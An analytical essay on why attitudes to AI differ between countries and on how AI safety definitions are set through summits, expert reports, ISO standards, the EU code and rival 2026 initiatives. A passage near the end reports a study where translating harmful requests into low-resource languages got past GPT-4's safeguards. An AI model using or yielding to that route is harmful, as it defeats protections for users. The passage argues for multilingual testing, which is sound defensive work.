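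The polling organisation Mandate surveyed nearly 14,000 people in the United States, Britain and seven other European countries. According to Social Europe, 50 percent of Americans and 46 percent of Britons said AI was already having a negative effect on society, compared with 35 percent of people in continental Europe. Between 41 and 45 percent of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary gave a neutral answer or said they didn't know, so they are better described as less hostile to AI than as enthusiastic about it.

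Welfare systems could explain part of the divide, since losing a job does more harm where the state provides less support. *Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (2024), which surveyed workers in nine countries, found Americans the most pessimistic about new technology and mentions social safety nets. But people in Britain, Canada and Australia were about as negative as Americans in YouGov's poll, even though those countries have public health systems, so workers who lose their jobs keep basic health care.

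### Experience with AI

People who use AI every day tend to trust it more and worry about it less. It is unclear whether using AI reassures people, so worry may not fade as more people try it. Gallup's Diego-Rosell told Gault that causality was "the biggest unanswered question".

Daily AI users can be much less worried about AI than other people even if using it reassures nobody. Suppose 50 of 100 people are worried about AI and 50 aren't, and that using AI never changes anyone's mind. If 10 of the worried people and 30 of the others decide to use AI daily, then 10 of the 40 daily users are worried, or 25 percent, compared with 40 of the other 60 people, or 67 percent.

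Age can also make it look as though experience with technology reduces worry about AI. In Greece, the Pew Research Center (2025) found that 20 percent of people who were online almost constantly were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 52 percent of those online less often. The share was 18 percent among Greeks under 35 and 59 percent among those aged 50 and over. Young people spend more time online, so the difference between heavier and lighter internet users may mostly reflect age.

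People who use AI often can still worry about it. Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026) reports that 68 percent of Americans who use AI daily told Gallup they were worried. In India, where more than 80 percent of employees use AI at work at least semi-regularly, the share of people who said AI products made them nervous rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, the largest increase in any country surveyed, according to Stanford HAI.

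Comparisons between countries also give mixed results. Mandate found that 65 percent of Spaniards used a chatbot weekly, compared with 47 percent of Americans and 37 percent of Britons, which fits the idea that users are happier with AI. But in a separate YouGov survey, 41 percent of Spaniards and 37 percent of Americans used AI for personal purposes, and Italians used it slightly less than Americans. Danes are much more optimistic about AI than Britons, yet fewer than 30 percent of Danes use it, compared with about 35 percent of Britons, according to Microsoft estimates cited by Economics Observatory.

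The gap between richer and poorer countries is older than ChatGPT, which is the strongest evidence against this explanation. The World Economic Forum's *Emerging Economies More Optimistic about Artificial Intelligence, Survey Finds* (2022) reports that people in less developed countries were already more likely to think AI would make their lives easier or better. About 80 percent of respondents in China and Saudi Arabia expected AI to change their lives, compared with less than half in Canada, Germany, France, Britain and the United States. Experience with chatbots therefore can't have created the gap, though it may have widened or narrowed it since then.

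### Trust in government

People may worry less about AI if they expect their government to prevent the worst harms. Stanford HAI reports that in a 2025 Ipsos survey, 81 percent of people in Singapore trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, followed by 76 percent in Indonesia. The average was 54 percent, and the United States had the lowest share, at 31 percent.

In Singapore, trust in the government seems to go with expecting benefits from AI more than with feeling safe from it. These figures fit the explanation in that Singapore and Indonesia are optimistic about AI and the United States isn't. But if trust worked by reassuring people, Singaporeans should also be calm, and ISCA, Singapore's professional body for accountants, reports that 58 percent of them feel anxious about AI. The international average for nervousness was 52 percent in 2025.

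Both optimism about AI and trust in its regulators may come from a general confidence in institutions. Someone who thinks officials, courts and large companies usually do their jobs well will probably expect good results from AI and from AI law. Suppose that, across countries, this confidence correlates at 0.8 with each of optimism about AI and trust in AI regulation. Optimism and trust would then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, even if neither affected the other.

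Trust in AI regulation and optimism about AI may both reflect a general confidence in institutions. In surveys by the research company Morning Consult, people were more afraid of AI in markets where they had less trust in the technology industry. If confidence in the regulator and confidence in the companies it oversees both go with a favourable view of AI, regulation itself is probably not the main cause. Researchers could check by asking the same people how much they trust the courts, the police and the tax office. If trust in AI regulation no longer predicted optimism after accounting for those answers, general confidence would be the better explanation.

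The type of government may matter too. *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) compared the Melbourne survey's results for 47 countries with a democracy index. People in more democratic countries accepted AI less and considered it less trustworthy. The link held when the researchers left out China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, and when they used democracy scores from 2017, before the AI boom. Taking democracy into account reduced the gap between emerging and advanced economies by 35 to 40 percent.

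Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people who are used to unexplained decisions from officials may be more willing to accept them from a machine. People may also defer to authority in general, or defend the institutions they live under. Or people in authoritarian countries may simply be reluctant to criticise a technology their government promotes. These explanations again fit Denmark poorly, because it is one of the most democratic countries in the world and its people are more positive about AI than Americans are.

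### News and politics

News coverage could explain why the English-speaking countries have similar attitudes to AI. Britons, Canadians and Australians can follow American arguments about AI without translation, and a resignation at a Californian company can be news in London the same day. Gallup's results partly fit this explanation. English is an official or main language in all the Western countries that Diego-Rosell named as especially worried, except the Netherlands, where most people speak it.

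Many people in Singapore, Nigeria and Ghana also read the news in English, yet they are among the more optimistic about AI. A shared language may spread worry only between countries that already have similar economies and politics.

Gault suggests that Americans are anxious partly because company insiders spent much of 2026 warning that AI could end all life on Earth. Those warnings may have added to the worry, but they came too late to start it. YouGov had already found the divide between countries in August 2025, and about half of Americans have been mainly concerned about AI since 2023. In each of the nine countries YouGov polled, only 9 to 16 percent of people put AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction.

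Politicians can also tell voters what to think about a new technology. Mandate found that as many as 57 percent of progressive voters in the United States and Britain considered AI harmful, while similar voters in Hungary, Poland and Spain mostly gave positive or neutral answers. This can explain only part of the difference between countries. If 40 percent of Americans were progressives and 57 percent of them saw AI as harmful, about 45 percent of other Americans would have to agree to produce the overall figure of 50 percent. That 45 percent is still 10 points above the continental average.

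Americans also have more direct contact with the industry. In Mandate's poll, 63 percent of them said a data centre next door would be bad news, two to three times the share in European countries. According to Social Europe, layoffs attributed to AI have not yet reached Europe in large numbers. Local disputes over power and water could make people dislike AI, but people may also oppose data centres because they already dislike AI.

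Ipsos' *Why do we worry so much about AI?* suggests another possible reason Americans worry: they may expect AI's harms, such as less privacy, to arrive soon and affect them personally, while benefits such as new medical treatments seem distant. Ipsos found some support for this when it asked Americans about particular effects. But it didn't ask people in other countries, who might see the harms and benefits the same way. To explain the national difference, Ipsos would have to show that people in more optimistic countries expect the benefits sooner.

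Even a close match between news coverage of AI and public opinion wouldn't show that the news shapes opinion, because editors also choose stories that suit their readers' existing fears. CARMA, a media analysis company, has data that could be used for such a comparison. It collected 6,006 articles from 45 markets in the first half of 2026 and surveyed 6,300 people in 19 of them. A better test would be whether opinion changes after a sudden increase in coverage whose cause is unrelated to local readers.

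### Stories about machines and the case of Japan

Before most people had used a chatbot, much of what they knew about intelligent machines came from fiction. *Imagining AI* (2023), a collection of essays edited by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, describes how writers, artists and engineers in many parts of the world have pictured these machines. Hollywood's murderous robots represent only one tradition. If fiction shapes attitudes, people who grew up with stories about friendly robots should be less afraid of AI.

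The essays are mainly studies of literature, art and history. They can show which stories a country has produced, but not how many people know those stories or have changed their minds because of them. Stories also last for decades, so they don't explain sudden changes in attitudes well. *The Terminator* was nearly 40 years old when American concern about AI jumped in 2023. At most, old stories may have influenced how people understood the new technology.

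Japan is the usual example of a country comfortable with robots. Commentators often attribute this to Astro Boy, the kind-hearted robot hero of a comic that began in the 1950s, or to the Shinto belief that objects can have spirits.

Some evidence supports the claim. Bautista and colleagues found that people in Japan were relatively comfortable with driverless cars and robotic surgery. The Brighter Side's *What do people think about AI replacing human jobs?* reports that Japan was among the three least fearful of 20 countries in a study of AI in six occupations. But the other two were Turkey and China, neither of which is associated with Astro Boy, and South Koreans are about as comfortable as the Japanese with driverless cars and robotic surgery.

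People can also be comfortable with robots without being enthusiastic about AI. Stanford HAI notes that people in Japan are among the least likely to agree with statements in the Ipsos survey, which includes statements about both excitement and nervousness. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that only 31 percent of workers in Japan used generative AI privately, compared with 69 percent in the United States. Workers in both countries expected generative AI to replace 20 to 30 percent of jobs over the next five to ten years.

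Employment practices may explain why Japanese people are relatively calm about AI better than comics do. *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?*, a paper on attitudes to ChatGPT, describes earlier research in which Japanese participants were less afraid than Swedish ones of losing their jobs to AI. This may be because Japanese employers are less likely to dismiss workers when they introduce it. If so, Japanese people on temporary contracts should be more worried than those with permanent jobs, even though both groups grew up with the same comics.

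### Cultural values

Attitudes to AI could also differ because cultures expect different things of a good doctor or judge. Dong, Conway and colleagues, in *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, surveyed 500 people in each country about AI working as doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists. They proposed that people fear AI in a job when the job seems to need human qualities, such as fairness, that AI seems to lack. If so, people should be especially afraid of AI care workers in countries where they expect great warmth from a care worker but doubt that a machine can provide it.

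The researchers registered this prediction before the study, and the results supported it. People in nearly every country were most afraid of AI judges. The theory explains differences between occupations as well as between countries, which a general liking for technology can't do. However, the same people rated both AI's abilities and their own fear, and someone who already dislikes AI may deny that it could be fair. Their fear would then be causing the low rating.

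Broader measures of culture have explained these attitudes less well. Kiss and Rosa-García added an index of individualism, the degree to which people put personal goals ahead of the group's, and found little sign that it changed the link between democracy and acceptance of AI. The independent and interdependent views of the self that Ge and colleagues studied may predict whether people want a machine with feelings, but they predict optimism poorly. China and Japan are both usually considered interdependent cultures, yet people in China are very likely to agree with the statements in the Ipsos survey and people in Japan are very unlikely to.

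Sometimes an apparent difference in values is a difference in what people expect to happen. Two people who are equally opposed to discrimination will feel differently about AI if only one of them expects it to discriminate. In the small study by Brauner and colleagues, the German participants thought it likely that AI would favour certain groups (+63 on a scale from −100 to +100), while the Chinese participants thought it unlikely (−23). The gaps were similar for AI that decides on loans (+58 and −24) and on employment (+53 and −38). Each statement received few ratings, so the exact figures mean little.

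### Why a few dozen countries can't settle it

Most of these proposed causes vary together. Rich countries tend to be more democratic and more individualistic, with older populations and more office jobs. Norway and Nigeria differ in all these ways, so comparing them can't show which difference affects attitudes to AI.

Researchers usually try to separate causes with regression, which estimates the effect of one while holding the others constant. Let *n* be the number of countries and *R*² the share of the variation in one cause, such as democracy, that the other causes in the model can predict. Other things being equal, the uncertainty of the estimated effect of democracy is proportional to

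1 / √(*n*(1 − *R*²)).

If income, age and education predict 80 percent of the variation in democracy, then 47 countries provide about as much information about democracy's separate effect as roughly nine countries (47 × 0.2) would if democracy were unrelated to those factors. Interviewing more people in each country doesn't help much, because it adds no countries.

Kiss and Rosa-García's fullest model has 11 predictors for only 47 countries, and they warn that a sample of this size limits how many predictors they can include. In that model, the estimated effect of democracy on acceptance of AI is about a third of its original size, and its effect on trust in AI is no longer distinguishable from zero. Three of the other predictors measure how much people say they know about AI, how capable they feel of using it and whether they have had training. People could feel confident with AI because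 they like it, so holding confidence constant may remove part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

Countries also aren't independent cases. Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States share a language, much of their legal tradition and a lot of their news, so these four countries, where YouGov found negative attitudes, may be closer to one observation than four.

Experiments can separate some of the causes. Researchers could give a random half of a sample in several countries free access to a chatbot for six months, then compare how worried the two halves are. If daily use reduced the share of worried people by 5 percentage points, and daily users were 20 percentage points more common in one country than in another, the difference in use would explain only 1 point of the gap in worry between them (0.20 × 5). A similar experiment with news articles about layoffs or medical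 advances could test the effect of media coverage.

Researchers can study causes that nobody can assign at random, such as income, by comparing each country with its own past. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) studied the fear of losing jobs to AI and robots using surveys of more than 48,000 people in 16 Latin American countries, conducted in 2017, 2018, 2020 and 2023. Education and political orientation were the most consistent predictors of fear. Researchers can also use this kind of data to test whether fear rises faster where incomes rise faster. Anything that stays the same within a country, such as its religion or its old stories, can't explain a change in fear there.

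Comparing people who differ in fewer ways is also useful. French- and English-speaking Canadians have the same federal government and similar incomes but follow different news. If French-speaking Canadians turned out to be as relaxed about AI as people in France, news or culture would be a likelier cause than income or law. Immigrants offer a similar test, because they bring values and stories from one country into the labour market of another.

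## How one country's definition of safety enters global standards

Officials, company lawyers and invited experts write the international rules for AI, and public opinion has little direct influence on them. Whoever writes the first draft usually decides which harms everyone else will discuss. A developer in Nairobi or São Paulo may later have to pass a test based on a definition of safety that a small group wrote in London or Brussels.

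### Four summits

In September 2023 the British government published the scope of its AI Safety Summit, to be held at Bletchley Park that November. It chose two kinds of risk from the most capable ("frontier") models: misuse, such as help with biological weapons, and loss of control. It acknowledged that AI could also spread misinformation, discriminate and automate many jobs, but left those problems to national governments and other international forums. This largely removed bias and job losses from the agenda before the summit began.

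Ministers, researchers and AI executives attended the summit. Chinese officials took part on the first day, but Britain reserved the second for a smaller group of mostly allied governments and companies, who discussed government testing of new models. More than 100 trade unions, charities and academics signed an open letter that called the summit a missed opportunity and complained that it had left out the people most affected by AI.

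| Summit | Governments that endorsed the main text | What they emphasised |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 and the EU, including the US and China | Serious or catastrophic harm from frontier models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ten and the EU, without China | Safety, innovation and inclusion |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60, including China and India but not the US or Britain | Access to AI, work, energy use and market concentration |
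| Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80, including the US, Britain and China | Access, skills and economic benefits, with safety as one theme among several |

The Bletchley signatories mentioned fairness, privacy and bias, but the practical work that followed was mostly about frontier models. In Seoul, 16 companies, one of them Chinese, promised to set thresholds for severe risks and not to release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

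The organisers of the Paris summit put work and inequality at the centre of the agenda, and catastrophic risk nearly disappeared from it. The US vice-president, JD Vance, told the audience that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Britain objected that the summit's declaration did too little on national security. Trade unions had called the earlier Bletchley summit a missed opportunity, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the same of Paris for roughly the opposite reason.

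By the Delhi summit, the organisers had replaced "safety" in the title with "impact". Leading AI companies promised at the summit to improve their tests in more languages and local settings, which was not on the British agenda. The Delhi text got the most signatures of the four, but it was voluntary and so broad that a government could sign it with almost any definition of safety in mind.

### The expert report

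The governments at Bletchley also commissioned what became the *International AI Safety Report*. Around 100 experts contribute to it under Yoshua Bengio, some 30 countries nominate members of an advisory panel, and Britain's AI institute provides the secretariat. This gives many governments a chance to comment, but the report's subject is still the frontier models that the British summit focused on.

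The first edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, divided risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It included bias, privacy, environmental damage and the concentration of AI research in a few countries. The second edition, published in February 2026, concentrated on emerging risks at the frontier. It kept separate sections on job losses and loss of control but dropped those on bias, privacy and the environment. The report didn't describe those harms as unimportant, but an official who uses its headings as a checklist will miss them.

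The list can narrow again when someone else uses it. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) recommends the report's three categories as an agenda for the new dialogue between the American and Chinese governments. It describes the first category as misuse by "nonstate actors", although the report's heading is malicious use in general. The narrower version is more realistic because the two governments are unlikely to negotiate about their own hacking and surveillance, but it leaves out the harms that governments themselves cause.

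Xiao expects systemic risks to be the least politically sensitive category, and includes the protection of children, employment and education in it. If that is right, job losses, which dropped off the British agenda in 2023, could become a safety topic again through talks between the two largest AI powers.

The United Nations has set up a body with wider membership, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members in early 2026 over American objections. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that the panel gives all countries the same evidence. It is unclear whether governments will use that evidence, since the United States, which has the most frontier developers, opposed the panel.

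### The technical standard

Standards bodies turn general aims into procedures that an auditor can check. The best-known AI standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards organisations based in Geneva published in December 2023. A company that adopts it writes an AI policy, assesses its risks and its systems' effects on people, selects controls from a list and explains any it leaves out, and reviews the results. An outside auditor can then certify the company.

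The standard sets no limit on what a model may output. It suggests objectives that include fairness, privacy, safety and security, but each company decides which risks apply to it. Auditors could certify both a Chinese company that counts separatist content as a risk and an American one that ignores it, because certification shows that a company manages risk in an orderly way, whatever its definition of harm.

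ISO's general guide for people who write safety standards defines harm more narrowly, as injury to people's health or damage to property or the environment. Under that definition, an unfair loan decision or a chatbot's political opinion is not a safety problem unless it leads to such injury or damage.

Each country has one vote, cast by its national standards body. A draft passes the main ballot if at least two-thirds of the participating members who vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 30 participating members vote and nobody else does, eight votes against would block a draft, because 8/30 is about 27 percent. Poorer countries could stop a text if enough of them took part and voted against it.

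But most of the influence comes earlier, when working groups choose the wording. Experts have to attend meetings for several years, and large technology companies can pay for this much more easily than a small country's standards office can. American standards officials also run the AI committee's secretariat.

A voluntary standard can still acquire legal force. Under World Trade Organization rules, members must base technical regulations on relevant international standards unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate. A country that took no part in drafting a standard may therefore have to justify departing from it.

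### The test developers must pass

The EU's AI Act requires developers that sell the largest general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce "systemic risks", wherever they are based. Most leading American developers have agreed to follow a code of practice, published in July 2025, that explains how to do this.

The code specifies four risks that every signatory with such a model must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Independent experts wrote the code, and their first draft also listed large-scale discrimination. They later moved discrimination to a list of further risks to consider, despite objections from civil society groups. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part in the consultation, but model developers also had separate workshops with the drafters.

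A bank in Ghana that uses a model tested under European rules may benefit from the tests for cyberattacks, but it gets no assurance that the model treats Ghana's ethnic groups fairly, because nobody had to check. A developer that wants to offer a public chatbot in China must instead address the 31 risks that China lists. European and Chinese officials can therefore both impose their definitions of safety on foreign developers that want customers in their markets.

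### Rival initiatives in 2026

Three initiatives in the second half of 2026 show how much the meaning of safety still depends on who convenes the meeting. On 16 July, 29 countries agreed to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, 10 African countries and 12 Asian countries among the founders. At most one of the 29 could therefore be a rich Western country.

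WAICO's founders want AI to be "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). They haven't said which harms this covers or who will test for them. Xiao notes that some people in Washington see the organisation as a rival to an American-led group, which may discourage US allies from adopting any standards it sets.

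On 9 November French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Its signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, misalignment and loss of control. The text (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026) does not mention labour, language, surveillance or discrimination. Its scope is close to that of the British agenda of 2023.

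Developers who signed promise to have ways to shut down models under their control, including during training. All signatories agree to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format. This could help a country without its own testing institute, if the tests cover the languages its people speak.

The Dutch government lists nine governments as signatories of the Paris Call, including Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists only six, omitting those three. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta, although the US treasury secretary joined the discussion. None of the WAICO founders named in the news reports signed the Call, which sets no common limits on risk.

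Two weeks later, Barbados and the UN held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, where Guterres urged governments to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that the suggested starting point was agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

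The Bridgetown participants supported keeping frontier models under human control, as the Paris signatories had. They also proposed regional pools of AI chips to give poorer countries a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). So, unlike the Paris signatories, the Bridgetown participants treated a lack of computing power as a safety problem.

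Guterres may struggle to get the framework. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) notes that the secretary-general leaves office at the end of December, so a successor would have to conduct most of the negotiations. The American government also prefers a different approach. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that in September President Donald Trump had several AI executives sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation. But concern about AI has spread at the UN. In Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), UN News counts 135 leaders who raised concerns about AI at the 2026 General Assembly, up from three in 2017.

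### The case for putting catastrophe first

Supporters of a narrow common definition point out that some harms cross borders. If someone uses a model in one country to design a dangerous virus, it can infect people in other countries, whose own laws will not have protected them. By contrast, a country can regulate hiring software by itself.

Suppose that ten countries host frontier developers, and that each has a 2 percent chance per year of letting a dangerous model escape or leak. The chance of at least one failure is

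1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18 percent.

The total risk falls only to about 17 percent if one country eliminates its own risk, but to about 10 percent if all ten countries halve theirs. A careful country therefore gains more from modest rules that every country follows than from perfect rules at home.

Competition gives governments a reason to require less testing, because one that requires expensive tests may lose developers to one that doesn't. Guterres warned in September against such a "race to the bottom on AI safety", according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026).

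A narrow definition also requires less agreement about values. Governments that disagree about religion, free speech and capitalism all consider a man-made epidemic a disaster. If negotiators had to settle blasphemy and racial quotas first, they might never get to biological weapons. Fear of disaster also extends beyond Western governments. Loss of control over AI was among the most common worries in Public First's poll of 15 countries, seven of them emerging economies.

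Catastrophic risks cross borders, which supports an international agreement on them but doesn't justify reserving the word "safety" for them. If "safe" on a certificate means only that a model won't help build a weapon, a hospital may buy the model believing that someone has also checked its medical advice. Fraud and election interference also cross borders, so crossing borders alone can't explain why an agreement would cover only catastrophic risks.

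### Critics in Africa, Asia and Latin America

Critics in poorer countries object that this agenda protects everyone from a possible disaster while ignoring harms that already affect their citizens. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) describes risks quite different from the European code's: faked videos in elections, dependence on foreign companies for data and computing, job losses, and the environmental costs of AI. Segun and colleagues argue that Africans have had little influence over the international safety agenda, and propose an African AI safety institute and tests in more than 25 African languages.

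Labour is perhaps the strongest example, because companies rely on it to make chatbots safe. In 2023 *Time* magazine reported that workers in Kenya had earned less than two dollars an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for an OpenAI filter, and that some found the work traumatic. Building such a filter can make a chatbot safer for its users while harming the workers, but a definition of safety limited to frontier models' dangerous capabilities covers only the effect on users.

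Political leaders object most often to depending on other countries. At the Paris summit in 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for access to AI for everyone, especially in the Global South, and for technology rooted in local conditions. That July, Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, warned against letting AI become the privilege of a few countries or a tool of manipulation for the very rich. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the summit in Bridgetown, the prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, argued that safety and inclusion are inseparable, because a country that can't understand and regulate AI systems can't protect its people.

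Mottley's argument is hard to rebut. A government with no engineers to examine a model has to trust either the company that built it or a foreign institute, and neither has much reason to look for failures in the local language. More chips would help only if some were used for testing, because a national chatbot built on cheap shared computing could be just as biased as an imported one.

The critics' interests also differ. Presidents and prime ministers talk about access, investment and sovereignty. They say much less about surveillance, which local journalists and activists may fear more, because the government often conducts it. Leaders and experts do not necessarily speak for the public either. Only 9 percent of the Africans in Asiedu and colleagues' survey saw a definite link between colonial history and AI, and Nigerians were evenly divided on whether AI would create or destroy jobs.

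The critics also have good reasons of their own to care about catastrophe. An epidemic would probably kill more people where there are fewer hospital beds, and the damage from a cyberattack would last longer where there are fewer engineers to repair it. Their objection is therefore a better argument for extending the agenda than for replacing it.

### Defining risk as a contest for power

Dong Ting of Tsinghua University doubts that a single agenda is possible. Scientists and officials repeatedly agree at conferences that AI is dangerous, but their countries continue to compete. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025), Dong argues that this happens because defining the risk has become part of the competition.

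Dong contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, whose blast and radiation physicists can measure. Nobody can yet prove to everyone's satisfaction whether the greatest danger from AI is unemployment, discrimination or a takeover by superintelligent machines. Governments and companies therefore promote the definition that suits them and look for technical threats and rules that fit it, and they succeed most when their definition is accepted as the scientific consensus. If "frontier models" are the danger, for instance, the American companies that build them become essential partners in controlling it.

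Dong still wants solid technical research and emergency plans, and doesn't conclude that the dangers are imaginary. But Dong thinks a single worldwide framework is neither achievable nor necessary, and would prefer "competitive governance laboratories", in which countries try different approaches, learn from one another and keep each other in check.

The history of the summits supports much of this. Britain, France and India each chose an agenda that suited them as host, and the harms under discussion changed with it. But Dong's attribution of existential-risk language to the United States was already out of date by September 2025. By then it fitted Californian researchers better than the US government, whose vice-president had refused to discuss safety in Paris. The theory also applies to China, since Dong made the case in China Daily, a state newspaper.

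A definition of safety can serve someone's interests and still be right. Insurers profit from warnings about fire, for example, but fire is a real danger. Judging the definition requires looking at the evidence for the danger.

The comparison with laboratories is also weakest for the most serious harms. If one country tries lenient rules for hiring software and they fail, its own job applicants suffer and other countries can learn from the mistake. If it tries lenient rules for AI models that can help design viruses, a failure may harm people in other countries too. Competing national rules make sense for harms that a country can contain and reverse, but not for those at the centre of the Paris Call.

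### Which regulators people trust

People disagree about whom they would trust to write a common definition of AI safety. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*, based on 25 countries in 2025, found that the EU was the most trusted of the three to regulate AI.

| Regulator | Median share who trust it | Median share who don't |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
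| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

Trust varied widely around these medians. At least six in ten people in Nigeria, Israel, India and Kenya trusted the United States, and more people trusted than distrusted China in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia. Only 7 percent of people in Japan trusted China. Ten of the 25 countries were European, which probably raised the EU's median, although 48 percent of people in the typical country outside the EU also trusted it.

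A year later, China came first in a smaller comparison of seven middle-income countries. A median of 43 percent trusted China, 35 percent the United States and 34 percent the EU, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). China led in places including Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka, none of which was in the 2025 survey.

The medians of 27 and 43 percent for trust in China come from different groups of countries, so the difference between them does not measure a rise in trust. The headline from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026), suggests a broader lead than the data support. Some of the change may be real, since Pew found in July 2026 that people in most of the countries it surveyed viewed China more favourably than the United States. But The Next Web reports that Public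 First's poll of 15 countries the same summer found that China trailed on trust, even though most people thought it led in AI capability.

These answers probably reflect views on foreign policy more than views on AI rules. In Turkey, 57 percent of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12 percent of those with an unfavourable view. For China, the figures were 55 and 21 percent. Few Turks are likely to have compared the two countries' regulations. People could therefore resist a sensible test simply because of which government wrote it.

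People often trust their own government more than any foreign one. In a 2025 Pew survey, 89 percent of Indians and 74 percent of Indonesians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. At the other extreme, 22 percent of Greeks trusted their own country, while roughly 40 percent trusted the EU. National control would therefore please most Indians, but many Greeks might prefer a different regulator.

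### A shared core with local additions

As a compromise, countries could agree on a short list of harms and each add their own. UN Secretary-General António Guterres came close to proposing this in Bridgetown. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, he said no single model for handling AI risk suits every country, but called for common terms, comparable evaluations, and for each country to become better able to test whether systems work safely in local conditions.

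*Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020), by researchers from Britain and China, argues that mistrust between their regions comes more from misunderstanding than from fundamental disagreement. Where people do disagree, they can still cooperate by leaving some subjects to each country and by agreeing on what to do without agreeing on why.

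Nuclear weapons are a good example of how countries can agree on a rule even if they justify it differently. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use them. One side might justify this by the moral responsibility of elected leaders and the other by the Party's command of the army. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues argue from cases like this and did not measure how much mistrust is due to misunderstanding, so their claim about misunderstanding is less secure than their claim that countries can agree on rules for different reasons.

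A harm should arguably be in the core only if it crosses borders, governments with opposed politics regard it as a harm, and testers in different countries can check for it and get comparable results. The entries below are judgments, not measurements.

| Harm | Crosses borders | Governments agree it is a harm | Comparable tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes, though many details must stay secret |
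| Loss of control | Yes | Yes, with different definitions | At an early stage |
| Criminal cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguards that fail in some languages | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Discrimination | Sometimes | In principle, but not about which groups | Only with local categories |
| Job losses | Sometimes | Yes, but not about the remedy | No, because they depend on employers too |
| Government surveillance | Sometimes | No | Difficult |
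| Separatist speech | Rarely | No | Yes, but the answers would be political |

Testing in multiple languages belongs in the core of a global safety standard, even for people who care only about catastrophe, because attackers can choose which language to write in. In 2023, researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. For 79 percent of the requests, at least one translation got past GPT-4's safeguards, compared with about 1 percent in English. Models have improved since then, but English-only tests would still miss this kind of failure.

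In 2025 the international network of government AI institutes ran a shared test of this kind, led by Singapore, on two models in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Malay. The testers used translated versions of the same requests, on subjects such as privacy and violent crime, and people and software both judged the answers. Kenya was the only African country in the network, so its experts had to represent a continent with some 2,000 languages.

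A common core would also save work. Suppose 40 countries each require 30 tests, 20 of which are the same everywhere. A developer who has to repeat every test in every country would run 1,200. If each country accepted the others' results for the 20 common tests, the developer would run those once and 10 more for each country, or 420 in total. Large companies could afford either, but a small developer from Ghana may be able to sell abroad only with the lower number.

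The second condition is a serious limitation because a core that depends on governments' consent will tend to omit what governments do to their own people. Many governments practise surveillance, so it fails the test even though it can cause harm. State hacking fails for the same reason, as do autonomous weapons, for which Guterres wants a separate binding treaty. A shared core can therefore be a reasonable list of what states can agree on now, but it would be a poor definition of AI safety as a whole.

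### Whether local values can justify censorship

Local additions are easy to defend when they protect more people, as when an Indian regulator adds caste to a discrimination test, but harder when they take away information about homosexuality or the freedom to criticise a president. Nothing in the Paris Call prevents such restrictions. Its signatories promise to comply with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, and one of them, Bahrain, punishes insults to its king.

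International law offers a way to tell such cases apart. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a government may restrict speech only by law, for a listed purpose such as national security or the rights of others, and only as far as necessary. A government that cites a local value to justify a restriction would have to name the harm, show that the restriction reduces it, and explain why a milder measure wouldn't work.

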